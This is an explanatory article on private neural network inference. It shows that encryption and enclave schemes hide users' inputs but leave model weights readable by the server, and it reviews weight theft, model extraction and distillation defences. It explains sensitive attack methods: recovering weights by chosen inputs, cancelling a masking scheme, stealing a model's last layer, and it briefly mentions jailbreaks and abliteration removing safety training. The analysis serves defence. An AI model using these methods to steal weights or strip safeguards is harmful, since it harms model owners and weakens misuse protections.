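# Private neural network inference when the server can steal the model

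## Who are the parties, and what can the server copy?

Private neural network inference means running a trained neural network while hiding information from a party to the computation that would ordinarily see it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. Training finds the weights by adjusting them over enormous amounts of data, which is slow and very expensive. Inference uses the trained network to compute an output from an input that someone supplies. The input may need to be hidden if it is, for example, a patient's scan. The weights may also need to be hidden, because anyone who has them and knows the architecture (the order and layout of the operations) can run the network anywhere.

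Private inference involves three parties. The model owner trained or bought the network and wants to keep its weights secret. The client supplies the input and receives the output. The server is the machines that do the arithmetic and whoever controls them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) defines the parties the same way and adds that the owner and the client each want secrecy without having to trust anyone else involved.

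Suppose a lab has trained a model that reads radiology scans. The lab has no data centre, so it rents space in one, and a hospital sends its scans there and gets diagnoses back. The lab is the model owner, the hospital is the client, and the company that runs the data centre controls the server. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same example, in which a medical company wants to sell diagnosis to hospitals worldwide through another company's cloud and regards its weights as valuable intellectual property.

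### Who runs the machines

In the simplest arrangement, the model owner runs the server and has no need to steal its own model. The owner still has to keep out hackers and watch its own staff, since an intruder who takes over the machines controls the server for as long as the intrusion lasts.

In the hospital's case a third party runs the machines, and some of the largest AI companies also rely on machines run by others. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, commits the company to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from two smaller providers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Anthropic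 cited concerns about pricing and access to computing capacity and accused nobody of copying, but a competing provider would have a clear motive to copy its models.

Or the client runs the model on its own premises. A hospital might insist that scans never leave the building, in which case the lab has to send the model to the scans. Schlögl and Böhme (2020), in *eNNclave*, give the example of a spam filter: customers do not want to send all their email to the filtering company, and the filtering company does not want to hand over its classifier. Client and server are now the same party, with the weights on its own hardware and all the time in the world to look at them. (Schlögl and Böhme use the word "server" for the party that trained the model. That usage works only while the model's owner also runs the machines, and it causes a good deal of confusion when reading about the other arrangements.)

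### What the server can read

A network does its work in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a further list of learned numbers that people usually count among the weights, and *f* is some simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, become the *x* of the next layer. If one row of *W* is (2, −1) and *x* is (5, 3), the processor has to multiply 2 by 5 and −1 by 3. An ordinary chip cannot do that without holding the 2 and the −1.

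At one point or another, the server's memory holds the hospital's scan, the activations of each layer, the diagnosis and every weight, all in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Encrypting the disks and network connections does not help, because the machine must decrypt the data before computing on it. An administrator with full rights over the machine can read its memory, and so can the software that manages the cloud's virtual machines. Grover and colleagues also include as threats attackers who exploit bugs in that software or gain physical access to the memory chips or the wires leading to them.

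A scan passes through the server in seconds, so the operator has to keep watching to collect many of them. The weights are the same for every query and usually stay loaded for as long as the service runs, so the operator can copy them with a single snapshot of memory at any time.

That snapshot is worth almost as much as the original, as RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The weights condense the data, algorithmic improvements and computing that went into training. RAND cites estimates that the computing alone cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of this and needs two further things, computing power for inference and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The architecture is harder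 to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them. A data centre that already runs the model for the lab has both.

The copying is also hard to notice, because the lab still has its weights, the hospital still gets its diagnoses, and the operator who did the copying holds any log of it. The lab cannot recall the copied weights or invalidate them as it could a leaked password. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and perhaps a second, based on press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Some other AI secrets are harder to steal whole. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), points out that know-how is scattered over code, documents and people's heads, whereas weights form a single digital artifact.

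The weights are large, though, and some defences depend on that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. An answer of 750 words, or about a thousand tokens, takes up some five kilobytes, so the weights are as big as 400 million such answers. A lab that controls its own building can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data leaves. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the lab could send out two hundred answers every second, while a full copy of the weights would take 23 days to leave. RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about this idea. Some thought it incredibly useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

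Whoever is right, the cap protects the lab only if the lab installs it. The operator of a rented data centre can copy two terabytes over an ordinary ten-gigabit link in under half an hour, or pull out a drive.

### What the thief can do with a copy

The obvious harm from model theft is commercial loss, but governments take an interest because of misuse. When the owner runs the model, they can train it to refuse some requests, filter others, watch for abuse and close accounts. All of these safeguards depend on the owner controlling access to the weights.

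Criminals already go to some trouble to escape these controls. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service that looked unprotected and captured the full instructions of an attack tool (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, 2026). The tool looks for other people's exposed models and uses them to plan break-ins, so the victim pays for the computing and the attackers avoid account bans. Its operators also had to include a long jailbreak, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing. They stole access to the models, which a victim can cut off by closing the connection or cancelling the key. If they had stolen the weights, nobody could have cut them off or banned their accounts, and they could have removed the refusals permanently.

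Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and users can easily remove the safety training with a technique called abliteration. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on these models "effectively meaningless". A thief could do much the same to a stolen model. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open weights help defenders as well as attackers because everyone gets them, but a stolen copy helps only the thief. The stolen model may well be one that its owner judged too dangerous to publish.

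Misuse of this kind requires hardware. A lone hacker could not run a trillion-weight model on a laptop, but a government or a cloud company could run it on its own machines. They would not need customers, since the most valuable use of a leading model may soon be AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make this the main use case in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they expect states to have strong incentives to steal such a model.

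### RAND's five security levels

The protection a model needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. These terms are now common in the field.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption of the weights; a cloud provider's data centre |
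| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few copies; access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; enclaves where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks; eight independent layers of defence |

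These are expert judgements from about thirty interviews, and the experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues, who lead a task force that hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, describe the attacker at that level as equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars.

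The AI companies do appear worried. Anthropic told investors that the threats it faces include nation-states, insiders and job applicants with false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the same prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by more than a month to protect its weights better, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would wait until January, partly for the same reason. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, though the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next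 AI model to January*.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Most of the measures in RAND's security levels assume that the lab controls the building, which is a problem for a lab that rents its data centre. Guards, visitor logs and searches for hidden devices keep outsiders away from the machines, but in a rented data centre the guards work for the operator, the party the lab is worried about. RAND lists the cloud provider's data centre as a protection at SL1, which is sensible against amateurs but doesn't protect the lab from the provider. The operator does not need a billion dollars to reach the machines, because it already has access to them.

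### Kinds of attacker and kinds of defence

Cryptographers therefore classify servers by how far they might deviate from the protocol. A semi-honest server, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. For example, a semi-honest data centre would run the lab's program exactly as delivered and return correct diagnoses, but secretly save an image of its memory. Ordinary inference offers no protection against even this mild attacker.

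A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. Suppose the lab has hidden *W*, but the server can still choose the input to a layer and read the result before *f* changes it. The server can replace the hospital's data with all zeros, which gives *b*. It can then input a list with a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, and subtract *b* from the result to get the first column of *W*. Repeating this with the 1 in each of the other places gives the remaining columns.

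Collusion means that two parties secretly pool what they know. For example, a protocol might give the data centre every weight with a random number added to it, and give the hospital the random numbers. Neither can learn the weights from its half alone. If the hospital sends its numbers to the data centre, the data centre can subtract them and recover the model. A hospital that runs the server itself already has both halves, so it can recover the model without colluding.

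A model owner has three main tools against these attackers. The first is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encryptions of 3 and 4, a server can produce an encryption of their sum, 7, or their product, 12, without learning any of these numbers. Only the key holder can read the result. In a multi-key version, the server computes on data that different parties have encrypted under their own keys, and all of them must help decrypt the result. Homomorphic encryption is slow and protects only what someone has encrypted. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not mature enough for AI inference at the required scale and speed.

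Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces. To share the weight 7 between two data centres, the lab picks a random number below 100, say 62, for one of them and gives 45 to the other. The pieces add up to 107, and dropping the hundreds leaves 7. Either piece alone could belong to any weight. Each data centre can add shared numbers using only its own pieces, but to multiply two shared numbers, the two have to exchange messages. The weights stay secret only if the two operators don't collude.

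An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor or a whole virtual machine that the hardware isolates so that even the host's operating system cannot read its memory. The weights are unencrypted inside it, and the arithmetic runs much as usual. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which code is running there, and the lab can demand one before it releases the weights. The lab no longer has to trust the data centre's software or staff, but it does have to trust the chip. Grover and colleagues explicitly assume that the processor contains no back door and that no attack has exposed its secret keys.

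## Why does hiding the user's data leave the model readable by the server?

In the standard form of private inference, the client encrypts its input but nobody encrypts the weights. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes a client with an input *x* and a server with a network *f*. The two run a protocol that keeps *x* from the server and *f* from the client, and at the end the client learns *f*(*x*). The protocol does not need to hide *f* from the server, because the server owns the model.

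The field's vocabulary reflects the same assumption. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It defines "model privacy" as hiding the weights and architecture from the client, and counts 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model. Some of those systems split the weights between several servers, but a system can meet this definition even if its server can read every weight.

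### One layer, worked by hand

Suppose a small layer has weights *W* with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and its input is *x* = (4, 5). Without *b* and *f*, the layer computes 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 and 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15.

A toy encryption scheme lets the server do this without seeing *x*. The client chooses a secret key, 7, and both sides keep only the last two digits of every number. To encrypt 4, the client picks a random number, say 13, and sends the pair (13, 95), because 7 × 13 + 4 = 95. To encrypt 5, it picks 31 and sends (31, 22), because 7 × 31 + 5 = 222. To decrypt a pair, the client multiplies the first number by 7 and subtracts the result from the second.

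| Step | Who acts | What happens | What the server can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | Encrypts 4 as (13, 95) and 5 as (31, 22) | All of *W* |
| 2 | Client | Sends the two pairs | All of *W*; the two pairs, but not 4 or 5 |
| 3 | Server | First row: 2 × (13, 95) + 1 × (31, 22) = (57, 12) | All of *W*; an encryption of 13 |
| 4 | Server | Second row: 0 × (13, 95) + 3 × (31, 22) = (93, 66) | All of *W*; an encryption of 15 |
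| 5 | Client | Decrypts: 12 − 7 × 57 gives 13, and 66 − 7 × 93 gives 15 | All of *W*; nothing new |

This works because doubling a pair doubles the number hidden in it, and adding two pairs adds the hidden numbers. The server can do both without the key, but it needs the 2, the 1 and the 3, which it reads from its own memory just as in ordinary inference.

Anyone could break the toy by trying all hundred keys. Real schemes have the same structure but much longer keys. *EI-DDLGN* (Yassin, Sayed and Taha, 2026) describes one in which the key is a long list of secret bits. A ciphertext (an encrypted message) is a list of random numbers followed by the sum of the random numbers that the key selects, the message and a small random error. Without the error, an attacker who knew a few messages could find the key by ordinary algebra.

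Real systems also pack many numbers into one ciphertext. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the CKKS scheme with settings that allow up to 32,768 numbers per ciphertext. The server can add two packed lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list, but it cannot pick out a single entry. It therefore reads *W* along its diagonals, which in the example are (2, 3) and (1, 0). Multiplying (4, 5) by (2, 3) gives (8, 15). Rotating (4, 5) to (5, 4) and multiplying by (1, 0) gives (5, 0). The sum is (13, 15), as before. The lists that come from *x* stay encrypted throughout, but the server works with the diagonals of *W* unencrypted.

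The server has to encode each diagonal, converting it into the same mathematical format as a ciphertext, before it can multiply the two. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier design, THOR, to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with eight billion weights, each layer needed 425,984 pieces of encoded weights. Preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds of matrix multiplication per layer. Their system, Themis, arranges the data so that one encoded diagonal can be used with several ciphertexts, which cut the time for multiplying by one layer's weights from 41.4 seconds to 5.3.

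Memory is just as much of a problem. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate that the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B would fill 112 terabytes, and they reduce this to 982 gigabytes by storing repeated values once. The encoded weights look nothing like the originals, but encoding uses no secret key and anyone can reverse it. Cerium's server therefore holds about a terabyte of readable weights for a model that normally takes up 16 gigabytes.

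### The steps between the multiplications

Between its matrix multiplications, a network applies functions that additions and multiplications cannot compute exactly. Designers get around this in two ways.

The first is to replace each function with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. One of the crudest substitutes 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5 for GELU, a smooth variant of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At *x* = 0 GELU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 0.5, so developers who use this method usually have to retrain the network to imitate the original.

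Fan and colleagues avoid retraining by fitting the polynomials more carefully. They run the model on sample text, record the range of inputs that each function receives in each layer, and widen that range by a fifth for safety. Then they look for the simplest polynomial that matches the function to within a set error over that range. The polynomial must be more complicated for a wider range, roughly in proportion to the width, and it can be very inaccurate outside the range.

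Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, is too steep for a single polynomial to approximate. Themis first divides the scores by a power of two, which makes the function much flatter, and then undoes the division by doubling the scores repeatedly. To double the scores, the server squares each proportion and rescales the results to add up to one again. If the proportions are ⅓ and ⅔, the squares are 1/9 and 4/9, and rescaling gives 1/5 and 4/5. Most layers need two doublings, and the last layer needs five.

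A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues count 5,890 bootstraps in one pass through Llama-3-8B.

The polynomials seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Fan and colleagues found that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. But they used only about a thousand tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption. Their paper still has a placeholder for the encrypted run's perplexity. The best evidence for the encrypted run is that it produced the expected next token three times out of three on a single prompt.

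The other way is to involve the client again. After the layer above, the server holds an encryption of 13. It adds a random number, say 60, while the result is still encrypted, and sends it to the client, who decrypts 73. The server keeps 40. Because 73 + 40 = 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the two now hold secret shares of 13, and neither can read it alone. They can then compute the next function together with a garbled circuit, as Mann and colleagues explain. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts the table of possible results for each gate. The other party evaluates the encrypted circuit gate by gate. It gets the encrypted versions of its own inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets a receiver pick one of several messages without the sender learning which. The result is again split into shares, the client encrypts its share, and the server goes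 on to the next layer.

The random 60 protects the server. Without it, the client would see the plain result of every layer and could work out *W* from enough of them. Protecting the weights from clients that break the rules requires a stronger protocol. The interactive method therefore protects the weights only from the client.

The interactive method's main drawback is communication. Das and colleagues cite 832 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes of traffic per token for BumbleBee, a system that uses homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and interaction for the rest. On a slow or distant connection, the many rounds of messages add delay. The polynomial method needs one message each way, although the client must first send evaluation keys, which let the server rotate and multiply ciphertexts but not decrypt them. Jayashankar and colleagues put the total size of these keys at 10 to 50 gigabytes.

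### What it costs to hide the input

Themis runs Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The THOR-style version took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. These times exclude the client's work, such as encrypting the prompt. Cerium takes 370 seconds on one H100 and 43 seconds on eight of Nvidia's newer B200s. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds on one H100 without encryption, so hiding the prompt makes the computation about 12,000 times slower.

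*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since cut the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight workstation cards. It contributes a compiler that decides how to divide the computation among the GPUs. Such comparisons are rough, since systems differ in what they encrypt and what they time. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and considered only one of the 1,891 possible pairs directly comparable.

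These times are for the first token of the reply. Later tokens each take another pass, and Jayashankar and colleagues leave handling them efficiently to future work. They recommend encrypted inference for jobs that can wait, such as a hospital's genetic risk predictions or a law firm's search through a client's documents.

Larger models are harder still. Das and colleagues found that the largest dense model run under conventional cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. They project that a 70-billion-weight model would need between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, even You and colleagues' eight workstation cards would need about 45 minutes to produce the first token from a trillion-weight model, assuming the model could fit on them.

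The speed is improving quickly, but none of this work is meant to protect the weights from the server. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public information and write, "nor do we protect the server's model weights". In Themis the client needs a copy of some of the weights, because it runs the model's first step itself, looking up a list of learned numbers for each token. Yassin and colleagues' network consists of learned logic gates instead of weights, but they too assume the server knows the whole network and state that they do not consider model confidentiality.

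Jayashankar and colleagues put "model stealing" out of scope because the client receives the model's outputs and could use them to rebuild the model. Theft by the server does not arise in their set-up because the server holds the weights in plaintext from the start.

### Talaria's split between two machines

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) presents Talaria, which avoids the slowness of homomorphic encryption by giving each client an enclave, a protected virtual machine inside the cloud. The enclave does the steps that need no weight matrices, such as softmax, and sends the matrix multiplications to the cloud provider's ordinary GPU, which holds *W*.

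To hide its data from the GPU, the protected machine adds a mask, and the trick is to remove the mask's effect afterwards without knowing *W*. With the same small layer, it goes like this:

1. During set-up, the protected machine sends the GPU a public list, (1, 3). The GPU multiplies it by *W* and returns (5, 9).
2. For each new token, the protected machine picks a secret number, say 10, and adds 10 × (1, 3) to the input. The GPU receives (14, 35) in place of (4, 5).
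3. The GPU multiplies by *W* and returns (63, 105).
4. The protected machine subtracts 10 × (5, 9) and gets (13, 15).

Talaria gives the same answers as the unprotected model and is fast enough that Huang and colleagues tested its protection on models of up to 70 billion weights. They attacked it with three published methods for recovering text from a model's internal numbers. The strongest attack recovered about 97.5% of the prompt's tokens from an unprotected model and 1.34% from one protected by Talaria.

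But the masking as described has a weakness. The GPU has the public list (1, 3), so it can triple the first number it receives and subtract the second to get 3 × 14 − 35 = 7. This cancels the mask, since the true input gives the same result, 3 × 4 − 5 = 7. In a real layer the public part consists of many lists, but always fewer than there are numbers in the input, so the GPU can always cancel the mask in some directions. Adding enough lists would prevent this, but it would also give the protected machine enough products to solve for *W*. An attacker who cancelled the mask first might recover much more than 1.34%.

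Huang and colleagues list "model privacy" among their goals, but they mean privacy from the client. Their protected machine hides the client's data from the cloud, while the weights *W* sit outside it on an unprotected GPU. They leave a malicious cloud to future work, but even the semi-honest cloud they assume can read the weights.

### When the server belongs to someone else

Leaving the weights in plaintext is reasonable as long as the owner runs the server. Encrypting them under a key that the owner also holds would slow the computation down and protect the weights only from an intruder who hadn't found the key. If the radiology lab from the earlier example has its own data centre, Themis or Cerium keeps the hospital's scans hidden from the lab, as the hospital wants, and the weights never leave the data centre.

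In *FHEON*, a toolkit for encrypted image recognition, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2025) are unusually open about the assumption. They let the server hold plaintext weights because, in typical services, the provider has "owned or maintained" the model. The "or" is a problem because a data centre that rents out machines maintains the lab's model without owning it. They note that FHEON could be extended to encrypt the weights too, but they did not pursue this. Their introductory diagram of cloud inference shows an encrypted model, so a reader who stopped there would think the weights were safe.

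Suppose the lab moves the same protocol to a rented data centre. The lab has to deliver *W* first, so the data centre can copy the model before the hospital sends any scans. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because it only covers what the ciphertexts reveal about the scans. Compared with ordinary inference, the protocol protects the hospital's scans much better but gives the lab's model no extra protection.

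The lab is worse off in one respect, because its paying customers have to use the model through encryption, which takes thousands of times the normal computation, while the thief has the plain weights and can run them at full speed.

Talaria also leaves the model readable by the cloud provider, which is a problem if the provider doesn't own it. The client's attestation covers only the protected machine, and the weights are on the GPU next to it. These methods don't help when the hospital runs the model on its own premises either, because encrypting the scans would hide them only from the hospital itself.

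Protecting the lab as well would require encrypting the weights or splitting them up, so that the server multiplies two hidden numbers instead of one hidden number and one it can read. That is slower, and the lab would have to decide who holds the keys.

The table shows who can read what in each scheme. "Server" means whoever runs the machines that do the multiplications.

| Scheme | Input | Output | Weights |
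|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Client and server | Client and server | Server |
| Interactive protocols, as Mann and colleagues describe them | Client | Client | Server |
| Themis, by Fan and colleagues | Client | Client | Server; treated as public |
| Cerium, by Jayashankar and colleagues | Client | Client | Server |
| FHEON, by Njungle and colleagues | Client | Client | Server |
| EI-DDLGN, by Yassin and colleagues | Client | Client | Server (learned logic gates) |
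| Talaria, by Huang and colleagues | Client and its protected machine; the server sees masked numbers and can partly unmask them | Client and its protected machine | Server |

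## Does hiding or blurring the model's outputs help?

The radiology lab's customers never see its model's weights, but a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can rebuild it or something close to it, which is called model extraction. Nearly all defences against extraction change, limit or mark the model's outputs. They make extraction harder for a client, but they don't hinder a server that holds the weights.

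### Solving for the weights

The small layer from the last section computes its first output by multiplying its two inputs by 2 and 1 and adding the results. A thief who knows the architecture but not the weights can call them *p* and *q*. The input (4, 5) gives 13, so 4*p* + 5*q* = 13. The input (1, 2) gives 4, so *p* + 2*q* = 4. Only *p* = 2 and *q* = 1 satisfy both equations. Each unknown needs one equation, so a row of a thousand weights plus its added constant takes 1,001 answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues first set out the general problem in 2016, when they extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow networks with a moderate number of queries.

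The function *f* makes this harder. Suppose one unit of a network computes *f*(2*x* − 6), where *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The output stays at 0 until *x* reaches 3 and then rises by 2 for every step of 1. The slope gives the weight, 2, and the position of the bend then gives the constant, −6. In a deep network the bends of thousands of units are mixed together. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) find the relative sizes of the weights layer by layer and then their signs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of attack to smooth functions such as GELU, which have no sharp bends.

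A thief may not need numerical outputs. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) extracted a network using only its final labels and signals leaking from the small chip that ran it. The network had 1.7 million weights, about 1/600,000 the size of a trillion-weight model, and the copy gave the same label as the original 93.2% of the time.

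Language models are hard to steal with these attacks for reasons besides their size. They take words as input, so an attacker cannot adjust an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. They also contain types of layers that the attacks cannot handle.

### Stealing the last layer of a commercial model

A thief can still get part of a large model from its outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack on the last layer, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the list has numbers, an attacker can work out the layer from the scores.

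Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers and three tokens, and the third token's score is always the sum of the first two. The model might produce the scores (2, 5, 7) for one prompt and (4, 1, 5) for another. Every later list of scores is a mixture of these two, so the thief can infer that the model has two internal numbers. The thief can also recover the layer's weights from the lists, up to a remixing of the internal numbers that no query can detect. For a model with 2,048 internal numbers, the thief needs slightly more than 2,048 lists.

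No commercial service returned the full list of scores, but some returned scores for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside one fixed token for comparison, and worked through the vocabulary this way. Recovering the last layer cost them $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and they estimated that it would cost $2,000 to $8,000 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they had found, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past that one layer.

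### Training a copy on the answers

A thief who doesn't need the exact weights can use distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model to give similar answers. The text of the answers is enough for this. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 23 million to Moonshot.

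That same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. These accusations come from a competitor and the US government, and they rest partly on account data that outsiders cannot examine. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (LBC, *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the early allegations against DeepSeek drew rebuttals before others renewed the allegations.

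At its peak, the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 35 a second. At a thousand tokens per answer, that would be roughly 175 kilobytes a second, so the cap of one megabyte per second described earlier would not have slowed it.

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8 billion weights on answers from one of 70 billion, using six published attacks with a thousand queries each. The copies averaged between 56% and 61% on six standard tests. They also ran four of the attacks with ten thousand queries, but the extra answers did not reliably help. A real thief would train the copy further. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, worked better than either alone,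 though they combined the two only in students of at most three billion weights.

### What the defences cost

Returning fewer scores works fairly well against the last-layer attack. Without any scores, an attacker can still raise one token's score until it overtakes another and record how large an increase that took. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 queries per score this way instead of a quarter of a query, about fifteen times as many. They suggested forbidding customers to see scores and adjust them in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Stealing Babbage's last layer would then cost around $120, which is not prohibitive. The restriction would also take away a tool that some honest customers use to keep answers in a fixed format.

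Rounding the scores or adding noise makes the thief's equations inaccurate. If the 13 in the worked example comes back as 14, the thief calculates 2⅔ and ⅔ instead of 2 and 1. When the noise is fresh each time, the thief can repeat the query and average the results, but cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many queries. Honest customers also get less accurate scores. Noise in the scores doesn't hinder distillation if the text stays the same.

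Some defences therefore alter the text. Antidistillation sampling steers the model towards wordings that teach a student badly. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at strengths that reduced the defended model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths the student did worse at first, but reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap. They think even a 10% loss would put off most providers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful answers, which raised its accuracy by roughly 50% compared with ordinary tests of the same defences. Their own defence takes 1.6 times the normal time to generate answers, against 2.9 times for the leading one. The newest work, *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), is a little more encouraging for defenders. It tests a defence that corrupts the style of the answers,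 and paraphrasing them with a program did not repair them for the student.

The large labs also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning and show customers a summary. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand summaries from Claude, GPT and Gemini models into full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded versions did about as well as students trained on the real reasoning in the two cases where the researchers could compare them. Hiding the reasoning therefore does little to hinder a thief, but it prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached an answer.

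A rate limit low enough to stop the thieves would also stop many ordinary customers, since Anthropic's February figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. Limiting queries per prompt could block the last-layer attack, but a thief can spread its queries over several accounts. The provider could notice this only by pooling every customer's queries, which Carlini and colleagues point out is itself a privacy risk.

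*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that a single extraction query looks plausible on its own, so monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two detectors recognised an attack that built its questions from templates, but mostly could not distinguish one that used ordinary public questions from normal use. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had logged their customers' conversations. Honest customers may now have to prove their identity.

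Anthropic does report one success. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from the Fable model because its safeguards blocked too many answers. It switched to models with weaker safeguards. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of narrow restriction sensible, though it also blocks some legitimate security work.

Watermarks instead mark the answers so that the owner can recognise them later. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 from the favoured half, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is roughly one in a hundred million. The drawback for honest readers is a slight bias in the choice of words.

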